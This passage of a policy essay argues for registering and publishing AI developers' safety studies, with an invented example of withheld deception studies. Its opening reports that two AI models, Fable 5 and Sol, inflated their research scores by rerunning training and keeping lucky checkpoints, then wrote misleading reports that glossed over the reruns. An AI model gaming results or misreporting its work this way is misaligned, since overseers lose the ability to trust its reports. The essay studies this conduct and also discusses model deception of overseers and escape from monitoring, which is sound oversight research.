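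Both models inflated their reported scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. The transcripts show that both recognised the effect this would have. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of a model in training. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods the models had relied on.

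This is biased production on a small scale, although the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods. Epoch's staff found the problem because they had the transcripts and checked every result. Someone who read only the write-ups would have believed the models had made progress.

Epoch tested research on making models more capable, so safety research may turn out differently. Owen and Bye also say progress has been exceptionally fast. Newer models did better on the same task, but they had probably seen the human method in training. Other evidence suggests the problem is broader than one test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes agents that make progress when success is easy to verify but struggle with open questions. Hong (2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard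 Epoch expects of its employees, and the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

AI agents are most useful for questions whose answers can be scored, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Whether a model is deceiving its supervisors is much harder to score, because a successful deception looks like good behaviour. If a developer met its quota with work that agents can do cheaply, it could publish far more studies every year and learn little about deception.

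An independent group could also use agents to cheaply repeat a developer's experiments or search thousands of transcripts for mistakes. The quota should count each question once, however many times an agent runs the experiment, and the developer should have to report every run.

### An invented example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer must carry out 100 safety projects a year and does so. Five test whether its released model deceives its overseers, and four of these find problems. The other 95 cover subjects such as harmful requests, coding errors and the model's resistance to hacking. The company's reviewers release 86 of the 95, but only one of the five deception projects, the one that found no problems.

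An outside reader finds an impressive 87 published studies, but only one is about deception, and it found no problem. The company can truthfully announce that it published 87 safety studies in a year and that none of them found its model deceiving anyone.

Suppose that a study finds trouble 80 per cent of the time if the model is deceptive and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. A reader who starts with even odds and sees only the favourable study should divide the odds of deception by four, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that the model deceives its overseers. Someone inside the company who starts with the same odds has seen all five studies. Each of the four troubling ones multiplies the odds by four and the favourable one divides them by four, which makes the odds 64 to 1. That person should be about 98 per cent sure that the model is deceptive.

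Now suppose the company has to register every project before starting it, but can still decide what to release. The reader can see that five projects concerned deception and that four of them were never released. The company withheld 9 of its other 95 projects. If it had withheld deception studies at the same rate, regardless of their results, the chance of at least four of the five being missing would be about 1 in 2,700. The reader has good reason to suspect that the company withheld them because of their results. But the company might say that the studies contained security secrets, and the reader could not check.

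If the company must also release every result, the reader sees what the insider sees:

| | Company chooses what to release | Register only | Register and compulsory release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety studies | 87 | 87 | 100 |
| Deception studies the reader knows about | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Their results | 1 favourable | 1 favourable, 4 missing | 1 favourable, 4 troubling |
| Reader's estimate that the model is deceptive | 20% | 20% to 98%, depending on why the reader thinks four are missing | 98% |

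The 98 per cent figure is too high for a real case, because five studies of one model by one company would probably share methods, and a flaw in those methods could produce four false alarms. Even so, the reader would know there was something to investigate.

The company meets its quota of 100 projects in all three columns, so the size of the quota makes no difference to what the reader learns. Registering studies and releasing their results also cannot help when nobody runs the study. If the company replaced its deception projects the next year with five more on coding errors, it could publish all 100 and still leave the reader at even odds. Only a rule about which questions the company studies would prevent that.

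### What the rules would cost

Compulsory publication could spread dangerous knowledge. A report on how a model escaped its monitoring might help someone else's model do the same. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a related objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, which would require companies to publish new algorithms and have an international consortium ban the dangerous ones. It argues that the banned techniques would accumulate, and anyone who broke the agreement could use them all at once. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* defends openness, arguing that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

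Forethought's objection is strongest for methods that make models more capable. In the invented example, the reader needed to know only what each study tested and whether it found trouble. A developer could publish that information within weeks and give the full report to the regulator in confidence. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which details were too dangerous to print, because a developer could otherwise remove findings that were merely embarrassing. Even a brief summary might sometimes help an attacker by revealing that a weakness exists, so the regulator would have to allow some delays while the developer fixed the problem.

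Compulsory release would also penalise developers for studying their own systems. A company that published four studies showing deception would face lawsuits and bad headlines, while a competitor that had run none would not. The Brown & Williamson lawyer's advice to stop producing harmful information would then make commercial sense. This disadvantage is the best reason to make certain tests compulsory for every developer. Limited legal protection might also help. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can often avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Similar protection for developers could cover reporting but leave them liable, as Bengio and colleagues want, for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

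Developers might also cooperate less. They now give some outsiders more access than any law requires, and a company that feared compulsory publication might share only the legal minimum. That would be a real loss, although voluntary access is least reliable when the findings are bad.

The rules would slow some research down. Scientists often discover things while looking for something else, and having to register a detailed plan would hinder them. A short entry giving the question, the model and the amount of computing power would be enough to show later that a study was missing. The rules should apply only to developers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that independent researchers often have to reuse existing data, which makes registration difficult, and that critics can then dismiss their work as exploratory. Developers in countries without a mandated share would also avoid the cost. The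 AI Futures Project proposes solving this with an agreement between the United States and China, but the two governments have not made one.

The most serious practical problem may be a lack of expertise. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly learn to judge the most capable models, so they would make developers prove that their plans are safe by writing safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that outsiders can test. Aircraft makers already do this. Developers know their own models best, but this approach also lets them choose the evidence about their own products. Bengio and colleagues would have governments employ experts and outside auditors to test the safety cases, but many of the people qualified to do that have worked for the developers or hope to.

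A regulator could start with duties that need little technical knowledge. In the invented example, a clerk comparing the register with a list of published papers could have noticed that four of the five deception studies had not been published.
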